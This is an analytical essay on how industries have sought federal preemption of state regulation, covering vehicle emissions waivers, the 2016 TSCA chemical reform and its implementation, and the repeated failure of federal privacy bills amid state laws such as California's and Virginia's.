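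The theory explains some otherwise puzzling features of the Act. One program imposed technology requirements on new plants in areas whose air was already clean, which would be odd if the law were aimed only at dirty air but makes sense if it was meant to stop factories from moving. Johnston also thinks Congress never intended the oldest and dirtiest industrial areas to pay the full cost of reaching clean air, which would explain why many of them did not reach it.

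Johnston's account is plausible for factories but works less well for cars. A limit on exhaust applies to a car wherever it was built, so it gives a car factory in Michigan no advantage over one in Georgia. The account also doesn't explain why carmakers wanted to stop states from setting stricter standards than the federal one. Law360's *EPA's Retreat On GHGs Reshapes Preemption Debate* (2026) points out that section 116 of the Act preserves the right of states to set stricter limits for stationary sources such as factories and power plants, while section 209 bars them from doing so for new vehicles. A federal minimum helps an industry that wants to burden competitors in lax states, but an industry that sells one product in every state needs a cap on how strict states can be. Congress provided both, so Johnston's account may be right about factories and defensive preemption may be right about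 cars.

### Greenhouse gases: a national deal and a divided industry

California began the second round in 2002 with a law to limit greenhouse gases from cars. The regulations that followed aimed to cut emissions from new cars by about 30% by 2016, and more than a dozen states moved to copy them. There was no federal limit on these gases. A catalytic converter can clean up most of a car's exhaust but cannot remove its carbon dioxide, so the main way to emit less is to burn less fuel. This made the legal position more awkward than it had been for smog, because a separate federal statute reserves fuel economy standards to the national government.

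The carmakers sued on that ground and lost in two federal courts in 2007. That year the Supreme Court also held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. EPA still refused California a waiver in 2008, reasoning that climate change is a global problem, not one peculiar to the state. The Obama administration granted the waiver in 2009.

By then the industry faced California's rules in a large part of the market, and General Motors and Chrysler were depending on federal money to survive. In 2009 President Obama brokered a deal that, according to Inside Climate News' *Will Endangerment Finding Repeal Trigger New State Actions on Climate?*, "essentially put California rules in place nationwide". The carmakers dropped their lawsuits, and California agreed to treat cars that met the new federal standards as meeting its own. As in the exchange DeShazo and Freeman had described,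 the industry accepted stricter rules in return for uniform ones. Because this deal didn't need a vote in Congress, it was quick to reach and easy for a later administration to undo.

The Trump administration set out to undo the national standard. Carmakers had asked the new president in 2017 to reconsider the federal limits for later years, but EPA went further than they wanted, proposing in 2018 to freeze the federal standards and revoke California's waiver. According to Raether, the industry objected that the plan threatened jobs and increased regulatory uncertainty. The administration revoked the waiver anyway in September 2019.

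The carmakers then split. Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen had already agreed with California to keep cutting their cars' emissions nationwide, at a somewhat slower pace than the Obama rules required. General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler sided with the administration in court. All of them sold in the same states and faced the same rules, so a general wish for uniformity does not explain the difference. The first group seems to have thought that a moderate standard with California's agreement would last longer than a weak one without it. General Motors changed sides within weeks of Joe Biden's election in 2020, and Toyota followed early in 2021, which suggests that the carmakers' choices depended a good deal on who they expected to govern.

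### Congress turns against the waiver

The Biden administration restored the waiver and later approved a much more ambitious one. Under California's new plan, the share of new cars sold there that must have zero emissions would rise each year from 2026 and reach 100 percent by 2035.

The carmakers had a better argument against this rule than against most earlier ones. A sales quota, unlike an exhaust limit, depends on customers buying the cleaner cars that engineers design. Electric cars made up about a quarter of new car sales in California in 2024, and much less in several of the states that had copied its rule. Carmakers in those states could have designed the required cars and still missed the quota, unless they limited how many gasoline cars they sold.

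*US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that Toyota, General Motors and others lobbied for relief. In 2025 Congress voted to cancel three waivers, including the one for 2035. It used the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress strike down a recent federal rule by a simple majority in the Senate instead of the 60 votes most bills need. A cancelled rule cannot return in substantially the same form unless Congress passes a new law. Congress had never used the act against a Clean Air Act waiver before. *EPA sends more California waivers to the GOP buzzsaw* (Guillén, 2026) reports that Senate Republicans bypassed the official who interprets the chamber's rules, although some moderates in their party were uneasy.

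In June 2026 EPA sent Congress four more waivers, one from 2009. Three cover California's older greenhouse-gas standards for cars, which stopped tightening with the 2025 models but stay in force indefinitely. The fourth covers small engines such as those in lawn mowers. The dispute is over whether a waiver is a rule or an order. The Congressional Review Act generally covers rules but not orders that decide a particular case, and EPA had previously treated waivers as orders (Mindock 2026, *A federal judge just suggested that EPA's Zeldin may have misled Congress*). EPA argues that the Act permits the review and forbids courts to interfere with it (Law360, *EPA Says Calif. Can't Stop Congress From Reviewing Waivers*).

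Judge Beryl Howell disagreed. On September 2, 2026, she found that California was likely to win, barred EPA from sending the four waivers to Congress, and ordered the agency to restore the situation that existed before June. Her ruling is preliminary and does not revive the three waivers that Congress cancelled in 2025. California's separate challenge to that cancellation was still pending when she ruled.

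### Can federal law block the states if EPA will not regulate?

In February 2026, EPA rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger the public, and with it all federal greenhouse-gas standards for cars. Federal limits on the pollutants that cause smog remain. Massachusetts, California and other challengers asked a court to review the decision in March, and the case was still pending on November 19 (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*).

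In June, carmakers urged the court not to reinstate the Biden climate standards, warning that reinstatement would force them to take "drastic actions" such as restricting sales of combustion cars (Guillén, 2026, *Automakers urge court not to reinstate Biden climate standards*). In the 1960s they needed a federal rule to hold off the states, but if Congress and the courts now remove California's rules, they can have uniformity without any greenhouse-gas standard.

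Whether states can limit greenhouse gases from new cars if EPA cannot depends partly on the wording of section 209 of the Clean Air Act, which bars state standards for "new motor vehicles or new motor vehicle engines subject to this part". Supporters of state regulation can argue that if EPA has no power to limit these gases, state limits on them fall outside the ban. EPA and industry reply that "subject to this part" describes the vehicles, not the pollutant. They argue that a new car is still subject to federal smog limits, so states need a waiver to regulate any of its emissions. The second reading fits the grammar better, and it also fits the purpose of the 1967 law, which was to spare carmakers a different standard in every state.

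EPA's broader position is harder to defend. The agency says that it cannot regulate these gases to address climate change but could still regulate them for local or regional harm, and that this remaining power is enough to preempt state rules. Engels, Kranz and Mergen (2025) observe in *EPA's proposed Endangerment Finding rescission* that the government has usually defended preemption here by pointing to EPA's authority to set nationwide greenhouse-gas standards. It cannot use that argument if EPA lacks the authority.

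The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned electric utilities, anticipated this problem and has consistently supported EPA's authority over greenhouse gases. It told Inside Climate News that without it, its members would face a patchwork of state regulations and lawsuits. The Supreme Court had relied on that authority in 2011 when it stopped several states from suing power companies under federal common law, and the utilities did not want to lose that protection.

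The Court is now considering a similar question under state law. Boulder, Colorado, and the surrounding county are suing oil companies for damage from climate change, and the Justice Department supports the companies. The department argues that Boulder's suit would supplant EPA as the main regulator of emissions. *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback* (Chemnick, 2026) describes this argument as awkward, because the department made it while EPA was disclaiming much of that role. The department can also argue that the Constitution reserves regulation of interstate and international pollution to the federal government, whether or not it acts. The Court heard the case on October 5, 2026. It may decide only that the appeal came too early, which would leave the preemption question open.

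In March 2026 the federal government also sued California under the fuel economy statute, which contains no waiver for the state. California has asked the judge to dismiss the case. If the suit fails, and the courts also decide that section 209 no longer covers greenhouse gases, California could regulate them without a waiver and other states would not have to copy its standards. Carmakers could then face the many different state standards they first asked Congress to prevent in the 1960s.

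## Chemicals: a weak federal law, new state rules and a second bargain

Chemical makers, unlike carmakers, spent decades under a federal law that restricted very little. Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 1976 to cover industrial chemicals that fell outside the laws on food, drugs and pesticides. A company had to notify EPA 90 days before making a new chemical, but it did not have to test the chemical first. It could start production after the 90 days unless EPA found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. About 62,000 chemicals already in use stayed on the market without review.

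EPA could order companies to test a chemical, but it usually had to show first that the chemical might be dangerous, which was hard without test results. By 2005 it had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals. To restrict a chemical, the agency had to prove that it posed an unreasonable risk, weigh that risk against the chemical's economic value, and choose the "least burdensome" rule that would address the risk.

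The preemption clause restricted states largely after EPA had acted. Once the agency issued a rule against a risk, a state could not keep a different rule against the same risk. It could still ban most uses of the chemical within its borders or ask EPA for an exemption. Where EPA had not acted, states could regulate freely, so the clause gave the industry little protection. This hardly mattered until states took an interest in regulating chemicals.

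### The asbestos decision

In 1989, after ten years of work, EPA banned most products containing asbestos, which causes lung cancer and mesothelioma. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). EPA had compared a total ban with doing nothing, and the judges held that under the law's "least burdensome" requirement it had to examine the options in between before choosing a total ban. They also thought parts of the ban were poor value. By EPA's own estimates, banning asbestos pipe would save three lives at a cost of at least $128 million. Banning asbestos brakes would have saved many more, but EPA had not properly studied whether cars with substitute brakes would crash more often.

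The judges had good reason to question the ban on pipe. But their reading of the law required EPA to estimate the costs and benefits of several options for every use of a chemical, and few chemicals had as much evidence against them as asbestos. The agency could have tried again with a better analysis but chose not to. According to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*, the decision led EPA to treat its power over existing chemicals as a low priority.

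In the first 40 years of TSCA, EPA used that power to restrict only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals: PCBs, CFCs, dioxin, asbestos and hexavalent chromium. Even that total overstates EPA's use of the power, because Congress had ordered the PCB ban and what survived of the asbestos rule mainly stopped companies from introducing new uses or reviving abandoned ones.

### States act, and the industry asks for a federal law

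State legislatures began to fill the gap in the 2000s. California banned two flame retardants in 2003, after scientists found that chemicals in the same family were building up in breast milk. Within months, the only American manufacturer agreed to stop making them. Maine and Washington passed laws on chemicals in children's products in 2008, and Minnesota banned the plastic ingredient BPA from baby bottles in 2009. Safer States, a network of advocacy groups, counted 71 chemical safety laws in 18 states over the eight years to 2010.

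In August 2009 the American Chemistry Council (ACC), the industry's main trade association, published ten principles for modernizing TSCA. Along with pressure from the states, the industry faced European Union rules that had begun to require safety data in 2007, and some retailers were dropping products that worried their customers. A stronger EPA could reassure those customers. It was also the industry's best route to uniform rules, because the existing law displaced state rules only when EPA acted.

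The ACC opposed Senator Frank Lautenberg's Safe Chemicals Act, introduced in 2010 and again in 2011, which would have made companies show that their chemicals were safe and let states go further than EPA. In 2013 the ACC supported a compromise bill from Lautenberg and David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican, that left the burden of proof on EPA and overrode far more state law. The bills differed in too many ways to show that preemption decided the ACC's position, but its choices are what one would expect from an industry that wanted federal law to limit state rules and would not accept a federal minimum that states could exceed.

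### The trade of 2016

Lautenberg died in June 2013, and negotiations continued for another three years. The House passed the final bill, named after him, by 403 votes to 12, and President Obama signed it in June 2016.

The Lautenberg Act required EPA to do work that had previously been optional. The agency had to start evaluating ten chemicals within six months and have twenty more evaluations under way within three and a half years. In each evaluation, EPA had to consider only risk, not cost. If it found an unreasonable risk, it had to propose a rule within a year and finish it within two, with limited extensions. Congress dropped the "least burdensome" test that had defeated the asbestos ban. A company could no longer sell a new chemical just because 90 days had passed, since EPA now had to decide on each one. The Act also let EPA charge companies fees to cover up to a quarter of the program's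 costs.

In return, the industry got limits on the states that varied with the stage of EPA's work.

| Stage of EPA's work on a chemical | New state restrictions | Existing state restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| No evaluation | Allowed | Stay in force |
| Evaluation of a high-priority chemical under way | Barred until EPA publishes the evaluation or its deadline passes | Stay in force |
| EPA has found an unreasonable risk but has no final rule | Allowed | Stay in force |
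| EPA has a final rule, or has found no unreasonable risk | Barred for the uses and risks EPA considered | Barred too, unless the Act protects them |

The bar on new state restrictions during an evaluation became known as pause preemption. It starts when EPA publishes the scope of the evaluation, meaning the uses and hazards it will examine, and it does not apply to the first ten chemicals. EPA began evaluating twenty high-priority chemicals in December 2019 and published the scopes in August 2020. With the longest extension the law allows, the deadline was June 2023, so the pause could last a little under three years. If EPA misses the deadline, states can impose new restrictions again.

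The Act protects state restrictions imposed before April 22, 2016, and anything a state does under a law that was in force on August 31, 2003. The second exemption preserved California's Proposition 65, which requires warnings about chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects. States also kept their powers to require reporting and to regulate air, water and waste. They can apply for waivers, and EPA must grant a waiver from the pause if the state meets conditions that include a scientific basis for its concern. A savings clause preserves lawsuits for damages. The industry got much less than a full ceiling. It also got less than the 2013 bill had offered, which would have stopped new state limits on a chemical that EPA had merely classed as low priority.

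### Who opposed it

The pause drew the most serious objection. EPA gives high priority to the chemicals it has most reason to suspect, so the Act would stop states from acting on those chemicals before any federal protection existed. Several state attorneys general opposed it for this reason. Industry replied that without the pause, a company might redesign a product for a state rule and then have to redesign it again for a different federal one. That is a fair point, but it depends on EPA finishing on time.

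Barbara Boxer of California, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee handling the bill, fought earlier versions because they would have overridden her state's laws. In 2015 Hearst newspapers reported that the file properties of a draft Senate bill listed the ACC as the originating company. The council replied that this did not show who had written the text. Boxer accepted the final bill after negotiators narrowed its preemption provisions. The Environmental Working Group, an advocacy organization, still opposed it as too slow and too restrictive of the states. Senator Rand Paul objected to its new criminal penalties and to federal power displacing state power.

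The complaint about speed was well founded. If EPA runs twenty evaluations at a time and each takes three years, it finishes about seven a year. At that rate, evaluating a thousand chemicals would take 150 years, and about 42,000 were in active use in 2022.

Supporters such as the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), another advocacy organization, judged that a working federal program was worth some loss of state power. Most states had little capacity to regulate chemicals, and their residents depended on EPA.

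### Ten years of evaluations

By late June 2026, EPA had finished evaluating 22 chemicals in ten years, based on figures in Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026): the first ten, ten of the next twenty, and two that manufacturers had requested. None of the twenty evaluations met the June 2023 deadline, and the first was 15 months late. A court order requires EPA to finish the remaining ten by December 31, 2026, but in late June it had published full drafts for only three of them.

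Rules have come more slowly than evaluations. Five of the first ten chemicals had final rules by the end of 2024, and litigation or reconsideration has affected all five.

| Chemical | Final rule | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Chrysotile asbestos | March 2024 | A court dismissed all challenges in November 2026 |
| Methylene chloride | May 2024 | A court struck it down in September 2026 |
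| Trichloroethylene | December 2024 | EPA has postponed some provisions; a challenge was pending in June 2026 |
| Perchloroethylene | December 2024 | EPA plans to amend it |
| Carbon tetrachloride | December 2024 | EPA plans to amend it |

In late June 2026 the other five still had no final rule. EPA had found in August 2020 that the solvent 1-bromopropane posed an unreasonable risk, and the final rule for that solvent was almost four years overdue.

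Lack of staff explains much of the delay. *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the program's budget requests stayed roughly level for six years after 2016 despite its new duties. Before the Act, EPA made formal decisions on about a fifth of new chemicals. The Act required it to decide on all of them, and it typically completed fewer than 10% of those reviews within 90 days. EPA officials told GAO that the main reason was a shortage of staff, though the auditors also blamed poor workforce planning.

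Policy changes and lost lawsuits account for more of the delay. Methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers, is an example. In 2020 EPA found an unreasonable risk in 47 of its 53 uses and cleared the other six, according to Bergeson, Engler and colleagues (2026), in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*. That evaluation generally assumed workers wore protective equipment. The Biden administration dropped the assumption, partly because some workers fall outside federal workplace safety rules and some employers break them. It also replaced the separate findings for each use with one for the whole chemical. The rule that followed banned 40 uses and allowed 13 under strict controls, with an exposure limit of 2 parts per million over eight hours, compared with 25 under the existing workplace standard.

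The Fifth Circuit threw out the rule and the finding behind it on September 15, 2026. *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026) reports that the court faulted EPA for judging the chemical as a whole and for assuming, without enough evidence, that workers go unprotected. The 2016 Act had removed one of the grounds on which the same court rejected the asbestos ban in 1991, but it kept the requirement that "substantial evidence" support EPA's rules. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, Engler and Schmit, 2026) notes that this is a stricter test than most federal agencies face. EPA now has to reconsider a chemical it first evaluated under the new law six years ago.

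The dispute over whether EPA should judge a chemical as a whole or each use separately also affects the states. When EPA formally clears a use, states can no longer restrict that use for the risks EPA considered, even though no federal restriction applies to it. The Biden administration removed that obstacle by withdrawing EPA's earlier clearances. If EPA goes back to judging each use separately, as the court requires, it could clear some uses again and block the states from restricting them.

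EPA has also lost in court for being too lenient. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, sent back a rule on the flame retardant decaBDE because the agency had not justified leaving waste and recycled products unregulated.

The asbestos ban fared better. Industry groups told the Fifth Circuit that it went too far, while a union and public health groups said it did not go far enough. Judge Engelhardt's opinion in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) dismissed all the petitions because no challenger had properly shown that the rule harmed them. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (2026), by a workers' compensation lawyer, calls the rule the first asbestos ban under TSCA to survive an appeal. The court did not decide whether the ban was sound, and the ban covers only the one fiber type still in commercial use. EPA does not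 expect to propose a rule on the asbestos already in older buildings and products until June 2027.

The ACC was among the challengers in both Fifth Circuit cases and is the lead challenger to the trichloroethylene rule. The record suggests that the industry valued having one regulator more than the decisions that regulator was likely to make, though a trade group can sincerely want a federal program and still think a particular rule is badly made.

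### States move ahead on PFAS

The states have been most active on PFAS, a family of thousands of long-lasting synthetic chemicals used in nonstick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam. In 2021 Maine passed the first law to phase PFAS out of nearly all products. Minnesota banned them in eleven kinds of product, including cookware and cosmetics, from January 2025, and will extend the ban in 2032 to almost all other products, except where using PFAS is unavoidable. These laws came long after the dates that protect older state rules, but they survive because EPA has not designated any PFAS as a high-priority chemical, so neither the pause nor the later bar applies.

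EPA's main action on PFAS under TSCA is a rule that makes manufacturers report what they have produced. The agency has repeatedly delayed the reporting period, which is now due to start by January 31, 2027. In August 2026 the Senate rejected a Democratic attempt to stop the latest delay. Susan Collins of Maine was the only Republican to support the attempt (Borst, 2026, *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline*).

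EPA's delays have left states free to regulate more than a dozen chemicals, but few states have written comparable rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *Delays in EPA's Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* (2026). Some may lack the staff or the interest. Others may see little point in passing a restriction that a final EPA rule would later override. If so, the Act limits states more than the number of laws it has displaced would suggest.

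### The industry returns to Congress

By 2025 the industry's main complaint was about EPA. That October, Representative Gary Palmer, an Alabama Republican, told a US Chamber of Commerce forum that a bill was coming and should ensure EPA approved new chemicals on time. The draft that House Republicans released in January 2026 would speed those approvals and narrow the health and environmental concerns EPA could raise about new chemicals, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Draft House Bill Floats Major Changes to Key US Chemicals Law* (2026). It would also change the criteria for regulating chemicals already in use. A Senate draft in February focused on new chemicals and would have renewed EPA's power to charge fees for 20 years.

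The industry has a reasonable case on delay. EPA had 571 new-chemical submissions waiting in June 2026, and a slow review can keep safer substitutes off the market as well as dangerous products. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on Reforms to TSCA* (2026) argues that problems in carrying out the 2016 law have undermined the predictable, risk-based system Congress intended. EDF's *Draft House Bill Would Gut Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) replies that the House draft would endanger public health, and in August more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law. More staff would shorten the queue without changing the safety standard, but EPA's 2027 budget request would cut the equivalent of about 61 full-time TSCA posts.

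Congress put off the changes as the midterm elections approached. It extended EPA's power to charge fees only until December 11, 2026, as Bergeson and Hutton (2026) report in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*. After Democrats won both chambers, Bergeson & Campbell wrote in *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (2026) that the outgoing Congress might still renew that power but probably would not make larger changes.

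### Whether the trade delivered

The 2016 Act produced more federal protection than the old law did. EPA had restricted almost nothing in the 25 years before the Act, and it has since finished five major rules, including the asbestos ban it failed to impose in 1991. But the results fall well short of what Congress required. EPA missed most of its deadlines, one of the five rules is no longer in force, and the agency is reconsidering others.

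The industry has not received much either. Preemption under the Act depends on EPA finishing its work, so the delays that weakened the federal program also left states free to restrict chemicals. Companies also wait longer now for approval of new chemicals. Manufacturers can ask EPA to evaluate a chemical at their own expense, hoping for a finding that would block state restrictions. By September 2022, EPA had begun only three such evaluations. It has finished two, both on chemicals that soften plastics, and found an unreasonable risk in each case.

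Opponents feared that states would lose their powers before federal protection arrived. That has mostly not happened, partly because the pause expires when EPA misses its deadline. They have more reason to worry about what happens after EPA acts. The agency expects to finish amending the perchloroethylene rule in 2027. If the new version is weaker, states will still need a waiver to go further on the uses and risks it covers, because preemption depends on whether EPA has issued a rule, not on how strict it is.

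## Privacy: a national law that never passed

Technology companies have wanted a national privacy law for years, but Congress has not passed one. Congress instead regulates privacy one industry at a time, with separate laws for areas such as medical records, bank data and credit reports. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and Privacy Law* (2025), Congress could have displaced state privacy laws but has mostly chosen not to, and as a result, much of American privacy law is state law.

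### Two floors and two ceilings

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), which led to federal rules on medical records, lets states pass stricter laws. So does the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which covers the data that banks and other financial companies hold. Peter Swire, who worked on medical and financial privacy in the Clinton administration, explains why in IAPP's *US federal privacy preemption*, a history for privacy professionals. The administration thought that privacy laws protect individual rights, and that states should be free to give their citizens more rights. Many states passed stricter laws on medical records.

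The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which governs companies that compile and use credit histories, generally lets states set stricter rules, but it bars them from adding any on certain topics, which *Fair Credit Reporting Act* (Welborn, 2003) lists. Those limits on the states were due to expire at the end of 2003. California had just passed a strict financial privacy law, which Gramm-Leach-Bliley allowed. Congress renewed the limits that December, and the Congressional Research Service found signs that members knew they were overriding California. In 2004 a federal court held that the renewal displaced state law only for credit report information, and that California could still protect other financial data. That was still roughly the position after four years of appeals.

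The clearest example of a ceiling is the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, which covers junk email. More than 35 states already had spam laws, but marketers could satisfy nearly all of them with one set of practices, such as honest subject lines and a working way to unsubscribe (Archie, 2003, *Spam Gets Canned Federal Anti-Spam Law to Take Effect January 1*). Then in September 2003, California passed a law that required marketers to get people's consent before emailing them, starting on January 1, 2004. Marketers lobbied Congress to override the law before it took effect.

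Congress did so with two weeks to spare. The Senate had passed its bill 97 to 0 and the House 392 to 5, and President Bush signed the final version on December 16. The federal law let companies email anyone who had not asked them to stop. It displaced state laws written specifically for commercial email, except for bans on false or deceptive messages. Regulators and internet providers could sue spammers, but individuals could not. Smith (2004) reports in *Junk E-Mail* that marketing groups welcomed a single law in place of a "patchwork quilt" of state laws. Debra Bowen, a California state senator, said the act legalized spam.

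If Archie is right, marketers tolerated dozens of different state laws until one of them was strict. That suggests they wanted to block stricter states more than they wanted uniformity. But the Direct Marketing Association had announced in October 2002, almost a year before California's law, that it would seek legislation because it feared that fraudulent messages were ruining email as a sales tool. California's law therefore explains why Congress hurried and why marketers cared so much about preemption better than it explains why marketers sought legislation in the first place.

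It is hard to say what consumers lost, because nobody found out whether California's rule would have worked better. Spam rose from 58% of all email in December 2003 to 64% in May 2004, but it had also grown quickly while the state laws were in force.

### California's 2018 law changes the companies' position

In June 2018 California passed the country's first general consumer privacy law, partly to head off a stricter ballot initiative. The California Consumer Privacy Act, which took effect in 2020, let residents see the data that companies held on them, have it deleted, and stop companies from selling it.

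Reuters' *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections* (2021) drew on hundreds of Amazon's internal documents. The company's policy team wrote of the California bill in a 2018 update, "We strongly prefer no regulation". If regulation became inevitable, the team would seek amendments to make it as narrow as possible. After the bill passed, a legal strategy document said that such trends had "caught us by surprise".

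By 2021 Amazon was telling reporters that it wanted one federal privacy law instead of a patchwork of state laws. It said the law should require openness about data practices, ban the sale of personal data without consent, and let people see and delete their information. When Reuters asked which federal bills it had supported, Amazon did not name one. The company objected that Reuters had relied on early drafts and outdated documents. That may be fair to some of the reporting, but Amazon's support for a federal law in 2021 doesn't show that it wanted one in 2018.

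In September 2019, 51 chief executives, including Amazon's, also asked Congress for a national privacy law in a Business Roundtable letter. Public Citizen, a consumer group, attributed the industry's new enthusiasm for such a law partly to a desire to avoid complying with California's act.

Schwartz (2009), in *Preemption and Privacy*, notes that Microsoft called for a federal privacy law in 2005, and that other technology companies joined it in a campaign the next year. Many states were then copying an earlier California law that made companies tell customers about data breaches. California's 2018 law seems to have made an existing request more urgent and won over companies that would have preferred no law at all.

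California's law also affected people outside the state. In 2020 Amazon began letting customers anywhere in the United States request their data, an example of the California effect. This suggests Amazon could meet at least this part of the strictest state law nationwide.

### A vote of 53 to 2

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 came closer to passing than any general privacy bill before it. It would have given companies a national standard, and given consumers limits on what companies could collect and a right to sue. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53 to 2 in July 2022. One of the late changes cut the delay before people could sue from four years to two, according to WilmerHale's *Federal Privacy Proposal Advances Through House Committee* (2022).

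The bill overrode state laws "covered by" its provisions, with some exceptions. That wording is narrower than "related to", but the bill covered so much that it would still have displaced most of California's act. Anna Eshoo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, proposed making the bill a minimum standard that states could exceed. Frank Pallone, the committee's Democratic chairman, opposed the change because it "would not set a true federal standard", SiliconANGLE (2022) reported. The committee rejected the amendment, and the only two votes against the bill came from California Democrats.

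A bill with that much support in committee would normally reach the House floor, but the Speaker, Nancy Pelosi of San Francisco, decided when the House voted. On September 1 she said the bill did not guarantee "the same essential consumer protections" as California law, according to Axios' *Pelosi rejects bipartisan privacy bill* (2022). Governor Newsom and other California officials had lobbied against the bill, and the House never voted on it.

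The bill's supporters thought California was blocking better protection for everyone else. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the committee's senior Republican, said the bill was stronger than any state privacy law, and nearly 50 civil rights, privacy and consumer groups had urged Pelosi to hold a vote. Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation* blamed Californians' pride in their own law. The supporters had a strong case, since most states then had no general privacy law. But Pelosi also said that states must be free to respond to rapid changes in technology. Buzbee objects to ceilings for the same reason, and the objection holds even if the federal bill was stricter in 2022.

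The bill faced objections elsewhere too. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for it, thought its enforcement was too weak. Some of the industry thought enforcement was too strong. The US Chamber of Commerce, for example, objected to letting consumers sue.

### The right to sue

An Illinois law shows why companies care so much about lawsuits. Since 2008 it has required companies to get consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans, and it lets people sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation. A company that scanned a million people's faces without consent could owe $1 billion, even if no individual could prove much harm. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one case under the law.

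Amazon argues that officials such as state attorneys general should handle privacy complaints. Consumer groups reply that one busy office cannot police thousands of companies. Both arguments have some merit, because large fixed damages can far exceed the harm done, and a company has less reason to obey a law that officials seldom have time to enforce.

McMorris Rodgers and Cantwell tried again in 2024 with the American Privacy Rights Act, which combined preemption with a stronger right to sue. This time House Republican leaders objected, largely because of the lawsuits it would allow. Civil rights groups withdrew their support after the drafters removed protections against discrimination. The committee cancelled its vote that June, shortly before it was due to start. According to Biometric Update's *US House committee signals comprehensive privacy push next spring*, such compromises tend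 to fail over preemption and enforcement.

The two issues are hard to settle together. A generous right to sue might persuade Democrats to give up state laws, but it loses Republican votes and business support. If the drafters remove it, Democrats have little reason to accept a federal law that bars states from setting stricter rules.

### Where the bills stand in late 2026

In April 2026, House Republicans wrote a bill, the SECURE Data Act, without Democrats. Hunton's *House Republicans Introduce Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill* (2026) says that it largely follows the framework most states with privacy laws have adopted. Before the bill's release, PYMNTS relayed a report that the draft closely followed Kentucky's statute, which gives consumers no right to sue.

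| | 2022 bill | 2024 bill | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Both parties | Both parties | Republicans |
| State privacy laws | Overrides most | Overrides most | Overrides almost all |
| Right to sue | Yes, after two years | Yes, and stronger | None in the Kentucky law it reportedly follows |
| What happened | Committee approved it 53 to 2, but the House never voted | Committee cancelled its vote | Members split by party at a June hearing |

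At the hearing, the head of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce said small businesses were struggling with differing state requirements. Brett Guthrie, the committee's Republican chairman, said the country was "competing with China to innovate" (IANS, *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data*, 2026). Pallone, now the committee's senior minority member, had already complained that Republicans had shut Democrats out. Hawaii's consumer protection office opposed the bill because a federal ceiling would stop state legislators from responding to new technologies (Maui Now, *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act*, 2026). Kerry (2026), in *Springtime in Washington means it’s time for another round*, judged that the bill had deepened the divisions that any privacy law would have to overcome.

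Congress has also taken up narrower bills. In December 2025 a House subcommittee advanced a package of bills on children's online safety, some of which would override any state law that "relates to" their provisions. Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, warns that courts could use that phrase to strike down a wide range of state privacy laws, because nearly every rule for technology companies concerns how they use data. By August 2026 Congress was considering a rewrite of federal financial privacy law that would give consumers stronger rights over their data, according to PYMNTS's *Congress Considers Overhaul of Federal Financial Privacy Law, But There’s a Catch* (2026). One compliance company counted 49 federal privacy bills in September 2026.

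Any bills that have not passed will expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027. A later bill could still win some Democratic support for preemption, since Frank Pallone, a Democrat, defended preempting stricter state laws in a 2022 bill that let people sue.

### The other route: milder laws in many states

While Congress was deadlocked, the industry promoted state laws it could accept, much as OpenAI has since tried to align state AI laws. The industry first tried this in 2019 in Washington, Microsoft's home state. A state senator's bill borrowed from European privacy law, and Microsoft worked hard to shape and pass it. Microsoft's president called legislators personally, and one of its policy directors marked up the final draft. The bill failed, but *Laboratories of Capture*, a study by Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland for the reform group Issue One, says it laid the groundwork for a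 law in Virginia.

Virginia passed that law in early 2021, less than two months after its introduction. David Marsden, the Democratic state senator who sponsored it, confirmed to Reuters that Amazon had drafted the bill and that he got the text from the company's lobbyist. Amazon's political donations in Virginia had grown from $27,750 in 2016 to $277,500 in 2020. The company also referred Marsden to an expert at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank it helped fund, and Marsden presented her to colleagues as neutral. (The forum says that it works independently and that Amazon is one of more than 200 donors.)

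The law gave Virginians the right to see and delete their data and to opt out of some uses of it, but they could not sue, and only the attorney general could enforce it. Marsden called the law a compromise and pointed out that before it, "consumers had nothing". Amazon said the law gave businesses certainty while protecting consumers. A lawyer who advises a consumer group told Reuters that consumer advocates had learned of the bill only shortly before it passed.

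The sponsor of Virginia's bill said that Amazon wrote it, which is about the best evidence such a claim can have. It is harder to prove that lobbying caused similar laws to spread. In April 2021 The Markup's *Big Tech Is Pushing States to Pass Privacy Laws* found bills in 14 states that used Virginia's framework or a weaker one and had support from groups that technology companies fund. But legislators often copy other states' laws, especially when they have few staff to write their own. Zeng and colleagues compare lobbying before and after each bill appeared, which shows that companies cared about the bills but not how much their lobbying changed the text.

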